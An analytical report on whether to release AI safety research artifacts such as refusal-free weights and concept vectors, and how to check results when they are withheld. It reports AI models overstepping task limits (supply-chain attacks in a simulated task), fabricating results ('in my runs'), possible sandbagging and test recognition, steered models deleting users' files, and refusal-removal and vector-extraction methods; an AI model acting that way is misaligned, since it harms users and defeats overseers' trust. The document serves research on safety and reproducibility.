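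Research teams pay little attention to how the risk of releasing a model changes over time. Lermen's team named no date or condition for reconsidering its decision to withhold its 70-billion-parameter model. In 2023, that was a strong model that almost never refused. By 2026, newer uncensored models had overtaken it, so releasing it would add very little risk. It would also let others check the figure of 5 refusals in 783. A team could include a condition for release in its original paper, for example by promising to reconsider once an equally capable and compliant model is free to download.

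Six teams are also a small sample, and probably a skewed one, because they all published something. The reader who found the weakness before Lermen did stayed silent. If the most cautious researchers often do the same, the public record makes the field look more open than it is.

The table sets the decisions side by side. A dash means that none of the works discussed above records a decision about that artifact.

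| Team | Weights | Vectors | Prompts | Code | Transcripts | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Withheld | — | Test questions on request, training data withheld | Exact method withheld | Samples published | Published |
| Arditi and colleagues | — | Published for five small models | Drawn from public sets | Published | Published for the same five models | Published |
| *RepIt* | — | — | Weapons prompts withheld until gated access is ready | Published | — | Published |
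| Tagliabue, Dung and Berg | Adapters published | Published | — | — | — | Published |
| Macar and colleagues | — | Anyone can rebuild them from the published words and code | Published | Published | — | Published |
| *Refusal Is Not Robustness* | Used existing open models | — | Attack prompts and templates withheld, test requests already public | Published | Withheld | Published |

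## How do AI companies report on versions of their models that they never release?

Like the research teams, AI companies must decide what to release and what to withhold, but their models are more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI make versions of their models that don't refuse requests. They withhold the weights but publish some of their measurements. Many of the published results appear in *system cards*, documents in which a company describes how it tested a new model and what it found.

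### What a refusal hides

A company that tests only the version it releases can badly underestimate what the model knows. For example, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored roughly 20%. The team then trained a private copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology. That copy outscored the experts, though some of its gain came from the biology training.

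Outsiders can't retrain a closed model's weights, but they can trick the model or split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to estimate the most help such an attacker could get.

Closed models usually have two layers of protection. Training builds refusals into the weights, and *classifiers*, separate programs that monitor the conversation, block answers the model would otherwise give. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Switching off the classifiers doesn't produce a helpful-only model, because the refusals in the weights remain.

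### Rates in place of weights

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes several kinds of measurement from a helpful-only version. In one exercise, specialists tried to plan catastrophic chemical and biological attacks with the model's help. They mostly used an early helpful-only *snapshot*, a copy that Anthropic saved partway through training. They rated the help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook, to 4, for the insight of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The card includes the ratings and a general account of the model's strengths and mistakes, but not the attack plans.

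Anthropic also ran automated tests, in which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic says that several of the automated test scores came from the helpful-only snapshot, because refusals tended to lower the results. This seems to contradict an earlier summary, where Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot.

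Details such as a model's name matter when readers have only the numbers. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two days later corrected figures in three sections where "Mythos" appeared instead of "Fable".

A helpful-only model is also an imperfect stand-in for the finished one. Anthropic's version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, as its predecessor had. The experts noticed that it invented doses and made errors of scale, and Anthropic thinks these mistakes may be worse in the helpful-only version. Both problems would make the model look less capable than it is, though Anthropic believes the refusals did not change its conclusions.

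Testing both the helpful-only and fully trained versions of a model shows what it can do and what it will agree to do. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run an online influence campaign on its own, while the fully trained version continued to refuse. Less than six weeks later, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, a change that refusal rates alone would not have shown.

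A model with its refusals removed can still do badly on a test deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic had another model grade 500 transcripts of the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. This check would probably catch a model that discussed its plan openly, but it could miss one that didn't. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A low score from an unreleased model is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

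### OpenAI builds the worst case

Before the gpt-oss study, developers of open models often estimated risk by counting how many unsafe requests the released version refused, which is a poor measure once anyone can retrain the model. In that study, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI went beyond removing refusals and tried to make the most dangerous version of the model they could before releasing it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

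OpenAI first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without lowering its scores on general tests. To make a biology version, OpenAI also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist datasets, including some of the company's own. It trained a cybersecurity version on 264 hacking puzzles, most of them from competitions.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open model, with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

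The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures came mostly from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. The trained model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. In the simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints.

OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level in both subjects. The team concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not greatly advance them. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

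That conclusion depends on a comparison with rival open models, which the team did not retrain in the same way. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But the study could also be too reassuring, because the training sets were fairly small and nobody tried putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the first round of training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one adding much, which is the weakness in the marginal-risk argument described earlier.

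OpenAI withheld the harmful versions' weights and described its method only in general terms. Anyone could download the ordinary gpt-oss and remove its refusals, so withholding the refusal-free version protected very little. Withholding the biology version probably protected more, because an outsider would have needed similar datasets and a training system as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also states that the company will not release these versions and that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests.

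The cybersecurity findings were soon out of date. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had evaluated to be well below High. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the level above High. A model is Critical under OpenAI's definition if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

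### Government tests with the filters off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests some of these models with their filters disabled. AISI explains in its account of one such evaluation that, as a trusted testing partner, it can switch off developers' cyber classifiers to find out what a model can do. In that evaluation, it also gave the models internet access because a capable attacker would have it.

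AISI recently tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

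AISI attached several caveats to the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be unreachable at the start, although the models still had no login details. The test is strong evidence that the newer models can do something GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, which have defenders and usually rely on cloud services. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

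The effect of switching off classifiers is less obvious when a test measures how a model chooses to behave. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the limits of a simulated security task set by AISI. It completed such attacks in 29.2% of its runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often customers would see it. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The comparison with the two older models is more useful than the rate alone.

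These tests can also cause incidents. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI published an incident report and later described changes to its security. Evaluators with privileged access have to contain a model that lacks some of its normal protections, so companies have one reason to limit how many people get that access.

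### Vectors inside closed models, and open dictionaries

Companies also measure what happens inside models that outsiders can't inspect. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and examines what they mean for the model's safety. Without access to Claude's activations, outsiders could do little to misuse the emotion vectors or check the results.

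The September system card for Mythos 5.1 describes another internal measurement. Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns the activations at one token into a written description. A Claude-based investigator compared these descriptions with what the model had written. In one case, the model wrote that its new version of a game strategy won decisively "in my runs", but according to the tool's description of its activations, the model "never actually ran it in the session".

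Anthropic published ten patterns of this kind and two worked examples, without saying how often each pattern occurred. It examined only transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot. The examples show that the tool can reveal something that isn't apparent from the visible answer, but readers can't use them to estimate how often the finished model fabricates results. Readers also have to trust the written descriptions, which can be wrong.

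Google DeepMind has done nearly the opposite with its open models. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a set of tools covering the entire Gemma 3 family, including the 27-billion-parameter model that Macar and colleagues studied. Many of the tools are *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large stock. Each feature has its own direction in the activations, so the collection, often called a feature dictionary, works as a large set of concept vectors, without anyone having to choose the concepts beforehand.

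Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation says the tools cover every layer of these models and suggests using them to study jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals. A researcher could use the dictionary to find the features involved in a refusal, and so could someone who wants to weaken the refusal. This probably adds little risk for Gemma 3, because simpler ways to remove its refusals were already public. The dictionary may still save people a lot of work. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, producing it meant storing about 110 petabytes of data, which few outside groups could afford.

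Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts a demonstration of Gemma Scope 2. A site like this can hide a harmful feature or refuse to let visitors steer the model with it, but that only stops casual users, because anyone with enough skill can use the full files on Hugging Face instead. To keep the feature from everyone, a company would also have to leave it out of the download, and even then people could compute a similar vector from the open model.

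### What the rules let companies leave out

Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which both affect what it discloses. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

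Companies can voluntarily sign the EU Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs gives its full model report to the EU's AI Office. It also publishes a summary if that is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and it may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The Code asks companies to give some independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety information and allows redactions.

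None of these rules requires a company to publish weights or vectors, so a company can report a rate measured on a helpful-only model, withhold the model and still comply. Redaction is a harder problem because readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. The public copy of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has the word "Redacted" in its file name, and the public has to take the company's reasons for the cuts largely on trust. A regulator who can ask for the full text can judge those reasons better.

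### Companies as their own examiners

A company that keeps a model private, chooses the tests and interprets the scores is evaluating its own work. Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations in-house. When the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 reached the range for its manipulation threshold, Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people instead of real ones. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic also chose the test and had an interest in the result. It also uses its own models as graders, and found that Mythos 5.1 judged bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, when told that a Claude model was responsible.

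Companies answer this objection partly by giving outsiders privileged access. Anthropic gives external evaluators versions that have had harmlessness training, versions that haven't, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. Irregular, a security company, tested the same model's hacking skills. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the hardest group.

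Outside testers find problems that companies miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, found two security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

Outside testing is only a partial answer, because the company still decides who can test its models. OpenAI calls its agreements with the two government institutes voluntary, and Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, thanks the company for its commitment to testing. An evaluator that wants access to the next model has some reason to be tactful. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra published the 29.2% figure, which was unflattering to OpenAI, within a month of the model's launch, and that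 is encouraging.

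## Can a result be checked when the artifact behind it is withheld?

Most readers of a system card cannot rerun anything in it, and neither can readers of a paper whose model or vector is private. How much this matters depends on what they want to check. A reader can *recompute* the result from the original model, vector or saved outputs. A reader can also *rebuild* the artifact from the published description and see whether it behaves the same way. The third option is to *test the claim on another model*, which requires only a clear account of what was done.

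Recomputing a result reveals mistakes in the analysis but repeats any flaw in the artifact. Rebuilding the artifact from its description shows whether the description was complete. Testing another model shows whether the finding is general, though the test can succeed even if the original numbers were wrong.

### Recomputing without the dangerous part

Readers can often recompute a study's results even when some of its materials are withheld. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a study of how refusal removal changes models' decisions, comes with all 21,600 outputs and its prompt and analysis scripts, so anyone can regenerate every table and interval. The team withheld the briefs and debate transcripts that the models had read, which came from a proprietary system, so outsiders cannot produce the outputs again.

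*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) takes a similar approach with activations. It saves the arrays behind its results, so that others can recalculate the statistics without running a model, and it never deposits model weights. But such arrays can reveal a concept vector. Some of them are differences between the activations for paired moral and neutral texts, and averaging these differences gives the vector. That is harmless for moral stories, but a team that withheld a weapons vector and posted the difference for each pair of texts would accidentally release the vector.

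A release can also expose text that its author meant to withhold. For *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) shared measurements on documents whose terms of use discouraged reposting, so he removed the readable text and kept the token numbers. Anyone with the model's vocabulary list can normally turn token numbers back into words, and he lists a vocabulary map among the things he released, although he writes that only someone who rebuilt the collection could recover the words. This matters little for documents that are already public, but a similar release based on transcripts of harmful answers would let readers recover those answers.

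A safer file for an injection experiment would have one row per trial, giving the concept's group, the layer, the strength, whether the concept was injected, and the judge's verdict. Readers could recompute every rate from it, though they would have to trust the verdicts.

### Rebuilding a vector from its recipe

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) gives a recipe that others can follow. The researchers wrote 200 sentences, half about pain and half controls about related things such as fear or non-painful sensations. They averaged the activations at the end of each sentence for each half and took the difference, as in the "bread" example. They then removed the main patterns by which the control sentences differ among themselves, and scaled the result to a standard length. For a given layer, none of these steps involves chance, so the same model and sentences should always give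 the same vector, apart from rounding.

Ferrara's near-perfect match with the published vectors on Llama-3.1-8B was in *cosine similarity*, which ignores the vectors' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, because the second vector is a longer copy of the first. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / 25 = 0.96. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and two random vectors that long almost always score within 0.05 of zero. Ferrara's rebuilt vectors scored 1.0000 for pain and 0.9999 for sadness and fear, so each is within one degree of the original. Hollowell found deviations about as large in his own emotion vectors when he changed only the numerical precision of the calculation, and his worst match was 0.9998.

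Withholding a vector protects little when the model, the method and the source text are all public, because outsiders can use them to recompute it. To protect the vector, the team has to withhold the source text. It cannot withhold a model that is already open, and withholding the method would help little because averaging and subtracting is so common that an outsider would try it first.

The wording of the sentences affects the vector. Ferrara also built pain vectors from third-person versions of the same sentences, with "she" or "they" in place of "I". Their cosine similarity to the first-person vectors was 0.73 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.67 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.63 in Qwen2.5-32B, which corresponds to angles of roughly 43 to 51 degrees. Someone who had to write all the sentences from scratch could easily get a vector further from the original.

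Even so, a substitute may be good enough for misuse. The first-person and third-person vectors shared most of their pain content. When Ferrara used the first-person vector to score third-person sentences, a random pain sentence scored higher than a random control sentence at least 93% of the time in all three models. He did not test whether the third-person vectors change behaviour as strongly as the first-person ones. Withholding the text therefore probably gives only partial protection, unless the sentences contain specialist knowledge.

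Withholding the text used to build a harmful-concept vector can hinder a critic more than the person it was meant to stop. Someone who wants to push a model toward a harmful concept can use a vector that points roughly the right way, so approximate text may be enough. A critic who writes new sentences and gets a different result can't tell whether the original claim was wrong or the sentences were too different.

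For uncensored weights, the training data is the equivalent of the source text, so OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss would be harder to rebuild than its refusal-free version.

### Testing the claim on another model

When the original model is closed, outsiders usually have only the third check. Hollowell used it on Sofroniew and colleagues' study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. He kept every setting they had disclosed but used the raw Gemma 2 27B model. They had not released the stories they had used to compute the vectors, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories to the same design.

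Much of the structure reappeared. The main axis among 171 emotion vectors accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude, and the second for 13.4%, compared with about 14%. Human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness correlated with the matching axis at 0.72, somewhat below the original 0.81. For arousal, meaning how intense or activated an emotion is, the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.66 in the original, but it held only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, and Hollowell declined to count it as a replication.

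Hollowell's results on Gemma are decent evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to Claude. But he changed the developer, the model family and the type of training together, so nobody can tell which change caused the differences in results. He also left out the original study's experiments on steering behaviour, which matter most for safety. Even a complete failure to replicate would have been hard to interpret, since Claude might have a structure that Gemma lacks.

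Outsiders also can't reproduce Lindsey's injection results directly, because he used production Claude models and unreleased helpful-only variants that they can neither run nor rebuild. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and Lederman and Mahowald's paper both found the effect in open models, which makes it more believable that the effect exists, but their results can't verify his 20% figure. Lindsey is also a co-author of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, so only Lederman and Mahowald's replication is independent of him.

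The table shows which checks remain possible after a team withholds different things and publishes the rest.

| What the team withholds | Recompute | Rebuild | Test on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vector | From saved results only | Yes, almost exactly | Yes |
| The source text | Yes, with the published vector | Roughly, with substitute text | Roughly, with substitute text |
| A vector and its source text | From saved results only | Roughly | Roughly |
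| Uncensored weights made by a public method | From saved outputs only | Yes, closely | Yes |
| Uncensored weights, the method and the training data | From saved outputs only | No | Yes, with some other method |
| Transcripts | The rates, if the judge's verdicts are public | Yes, by running the model again | Yes |
| A closed model | From saved outputs only | No | Yes |

Outsiders used the code and trial logs released with *The Pain Axis* to rerun its button experiment, in which steered models had chosen destructive options. They concluded, as the paper's latest version does, that the models were not seeking relief from pain. One researcher, Dillon Plunkett, shared an analysis of random vectors with the original team, which then tested 100 more random vectors. Across the five harmful buttons that also offered relief, the pain vector produced more harmful choices than 78 of those 100. The pain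 vector still had an effect, but a less impressive one than a comparison with an unsteered model would suggest.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) used the sentence sets to test whether simple word associations could explain the pain vector. Fixed word vectors, which a computer learns from which words appear near each other, partly distinguished pain from everyday statements but only weakly from intense positive experiences. The language models' own vectors separated pain from both. This test needed the sentences but not the pain vector, so withholding the sentences would have blocked it.

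### Reporting rates that readers can judge

Readers without the artifact have to judge a result by how the team reports it. Suppose a team injects nothing in 100 trials and the model never claims to detect anything. The true false positive rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, which statisticians call a one-sided 95% bound:

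p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials with no false positives | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When a test finds no cases, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. This formula gives the limit of about 3% on Lindsey's false positives mentioned earlier. Lederman and Mahowald found no false positives in 30 control trials for Qwen, so the rate there could still be almost 10%. Ferrara ran 120 trials per condition, so where he found no cases he could claim only that the rate was below 2.5%.

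The usual error bar is misleading when the observed rate is zero. The standard error of a rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is then also zero, so a graph would show no uncertainty even after only ten trials. An exact binomial confidence bound avoids this problem.

The trials also have to be independent. A model set to always choose the most likely next token will give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, so repeating one control prompt 100 times adds little to a single trial. Lindsey allowed random variation in the answers he counted. In his version of the button task, Ferrara ran the same 101 scenarios repeatedly and calculated his intervals by resampling whole scenarios, because answers to the same scenario tend to agree.

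A report should include more than one kind of control, since any disturbance to a model can change its answers. Tagliabue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photos over doing nothing in 75% of trials with the pain vector, 13% with a random vector of the same length, and none without steering. Some of the effect therefore comes from the disturbance itself. Ferrara went further in his main experiments by adjusting his random vectors until they altered the model's output about as much as the pain vector did. He also had the model report on its own altered answer with no vector active, to see how much it could infer from the text.

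Results also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares seven versions of the injection prompt. Describing what an injection might feel like, or asking, without mentioning injections, whether the model noticed anything unusual, raised false positives and lowered detection. These prompts are harmless even when the injected concept is harmful, so a team has no safety reason to withhold them.

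The same goes for the instructions to the judge, the second model that classifies the answers. Ferrara printed his instructions in full and used a judge from a different model family, though no person checked its verdicts. When the transcripts are private, a team should have people grade a sample and report how often those graders agree with the judge, because readers can't regrade the answers themselves.

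Detection rates also vary widely between concepts, which an average doesn't show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divides its 500 words into two groups by how often the model detected each word, and the groups have detection rates of 66.1% and 8.8%. Dividing them this way guaranteed a gap, but its size shows that readers can learn little about any one concept from an overall rate. A study that mixed weapons, deception and bread could report a respectable average even if the model never detected the weapons. The team should choose its groups before seeing the results and report a rate for each.

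A team should also disclose how many settings it tried. Ferrara lists all 22 apparent positive results from the 441 comparisons he could score in one set of experiments, and warns that some such results would arise by chance. If a team reported only its best layer and strength, and nobody else had the vector, readers could not find the failures. Readers also cannot detect misreporting from a reporting standard alone, so someone outside the team sometimes needs access to the artifact.

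### Giving access to some people

The most familiar form of gated access is a *gated repository* of files. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), an interpretability study, plans to use one for artificial sentences expressing depression, some of which refer to suicidal thoughts. Its code and sentences on other subjects will be public. This seems proportionate, because researchers can request the sensitive sentences for replication and anyone can check the rest.

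Gates vary in how strict they are. Hollowell describes Gemma 2's base model as both public and gated, so a gate may keep few people out. A stricter gate needs someone to keep reviewing applications, and it fails if one approved person shares the files. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about two weeks the weights were on public file-sharing networks.

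Strict access rules can also exclude useful critics who have no institution to vouch for them. *World Properties without World Models* cites an independent review of the pain study, credited only to "pain-axis-review contributors", that tested whether the sentences' surface wording explained the result and concluded that it did not. A team choosing among applicants may find reasons to prefer friendly ones. Publishing the criteria and the number of refusals would help, as would having someone outside the team decide.

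*Hosted access* lets people send queries to a model on the owner's computers without receiving the weights. Neuronpedia offers something similar for exploring features in open models. The owner can monitor what people ask, but has to pay for the hardware. Hollowell ran his 27-billion-parameter model on a single data-centre GPU, whereas Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision requires at least $300,000 of hardware.

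Hosting can still give away the artifact. Concept injection changes the activations from h to h + α · v. If the service returns activations, a user can request them at the injection layer with and without the injection and subtract:

(h + α · v) − h = α · v

The user now has the vector except for its scale, which hardly matters. A hosted uncensored model is simpler to misuse, because it answers harmful requests from anyone with an account. To let users check a detection rate, the service could run a fixed set of prompts and return only the judge's verdicts, but then users could not try the unexpected tests that tend to find problems.

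Users also need to know that the service is running the right model, and *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to check. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, then records some of the numbers computed for each answer and commits to those as well. Auditors send queries that look like any other user's, then identify themselves after getting an answer and demand proof that it came from the promised model. For the largest open models, the records take only about a kilobyte per token.

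An outside team can also repeat the experiment, with private access if necessary. Ferrara's rerun of the button task shows how this can help, although it used public files. With the same model and adapter, the pain vector led to deleting the user's files in 36.4% of his trials and the photos in 52.2%, which roughly matched the 30.2% and 54.7% in the original logs. He also found that without the adapter, the model deleted the photos in 92.1% of trials when that button came first in the description and 15.8% when it came second. Much of the effect in that task was therefore a shift toward the first option. The latest version of *The Pain Axis* also reports that order matters on several pairs of buttons.

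Repeating a study can take little computing (Hollowell's whole project took about 30 GPU-hours), but skilled people have to spend weeks on work that may earn them little credit. Giving them private access creates another copy that could leak. If the original team chooses who repeats the study, it may choose people who share its assumptions. Hollowell tried an easier substitute, instructing a new Claude session to refute each of his claims by recalculating it from the released files. Every number it could recalculate held up, but it could not check those that needed the model's weights or the unreleased documents. A team could also run such an audit on private files, if readers had some assurance that the auditor received the real ones.

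### Fixing the artifact for later

A *cryptographic hash* can provide part of that assurance. It is a short string computed from a file, and changing one bit of the file produces a different string. If a team publishes the hash of its vector with the paper, anyone who later receives a file can check whether it is the same one. Hollowell published a hash for his collection of test documents, which he could not repost. He hadn't recorded which versions of the source datasets he used, so if the datasets have changed, even someone who follows his instructions correctly will get a different hash.

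A hash only tests whether two files are identical. Ferrara's rebuilt sadness vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the original, but it would fail this test just as a random vector would. Checking a rebuilt vector requires the original or someone who can compare the two privately.

A plain hash can also reveal a short secret. If a team publishes the hash of one harmful prompt, anyone can hash thousands of likely prompts until one matches. A *commitment* prevents this by mixing in a long random number that the team keeps secret until the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists two properties a commitment needs: nobody can learn the contents from it, and the team cannot later open it to reveal different contents. In the certification process that paper describes, a company sees the audit data before committing to its model. The company could therefore tune the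 model to the test, and cryptography would not detect this.

*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends stricter rules for disputes over who owns a model, and most of them would also work for withheld artifacts. The commitment should have an independent timestamp and cover the decision threshold as well as the files. Nobody may adjust the test afterwards or leave out failed tests, and if the commitment is missing, the outcome is inconclusive.

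Even then, a team could commit to ten vectors and release only the one that worked, or lose the file, or refuse to release anything. The commitment also doesn't prove that the published rates came from the committed file; an auditor still has to run it. But making a commitment takes almost no effort, and it makes a later release more useful. If Lermen and colleagues had published one in 2023 and released their altered model now, readers could confirm that it was the model they had committed to.

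## Who reviews this work, and when?

A team can most easily set up a commitment or a gated repository before its paper comes out, so it matters who sees the plans by then. Suppose two researchers on a fellowship want to extend the comparison by Macar and colleagues. They plan to remove the refusals from an open chat model, inject 60 everyday words and 20 harmful concepts, such as deception and poisoning, and report how the detection rate changes. The table lists the people who could stop or change this study, roughly in the order they would hear of it.

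| Stage | Who can step in | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A mentor, supervisor or employer | Redirect the study or refuse to support it |
| Funding | The funder | Refuse the money or attach conditions |
| Before the experiments | A university ethics board | Forbid the study, but only if it involves people |
| Preprint and files | The researchers, and their employer if they have one | Decide what goes online |
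| Hosting | The site that holds the files | Delete them, usually after a complaint |
| Conference | Reviewers, ethics reviewers and chairs | Ask for changes or reject the paper |
| After publication | The conference | Withdraw the paper's published status |

Conferences have the most detailed rules about releases, but they often apply them when the files are already online.

### Ethics boards review research on people

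A university ethics board (an institutional review board, or IRB, in the US) can forbid a study from starting. No one else in the table has such clear power so early. But the US federal regulations, known as the Common Rule, define a human subject as a living individual whom the researcher interacts with to gather information, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A language model doesn't qualify, so the two researchers would normally have nothing to submit.

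The board would have a reason to review the study if the researchers recruited participants, for example to judge how persuasive the uncensored model was. But under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research. The board would therefore consider the risks to participants, and would have little to say about how strangers might use the weights.

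NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also asks about ethics board approval only for research with human subjects, and all other authors may answer "N/A". That answer is truthful for most interpretability papers, but a reader could easily mistake it for a sign that someone had looked at the risks. ACM CCS (2026), a computer security conference, warns authors that board approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient to show that they acted ethically.

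### Mentors and employers

On a fellowship, the mentor is often the first outsider to hear of a study and can change it before anyone has written any code. A mentor who knows the field may judge the risk better than a university board. But mentors often become co-authors, and then they want the paper to succeed as much as the fellows do. In *The Only Way is Ethics*, Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) advise researchers who work with language models to consult an ethics board, or set one up if necessary, and to build checks into the project instead of leaving them to the end. A fellowship programme could follow this advice with little extra work by having a mentor from another project read the release plan.

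Companies can impose a stricter review because they control the files. OpenAI's internal advisory group, for instance, reviewed the tests of the harmful gpt-oss versions. A company's reviewers may also withhold results for reasons unrelated to safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI, partly to protect its competitive position. If a company withholds a vector without explaining why, outsiders can't tell whether safety was the reason.

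### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS authors must attach a checklist of 16 questions, and the conference rejects papers without it before review. The question most relevant to an uncensored model is about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS gives usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters as examples. Of these, only restricted access is likely to slow down someone who wants to use an uncensored model for harm, because anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the guidelines and leave out the filters.

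The question also mentions only models and data, so a team that publishes code and a refusal direction could claim that the question doesn't apply, even though the two together are nearly equivalent to uncensored weights. That team would still have to answer a broader question about the paper's possible harms, where NeurIPS lists gated release as one way to reduce them.

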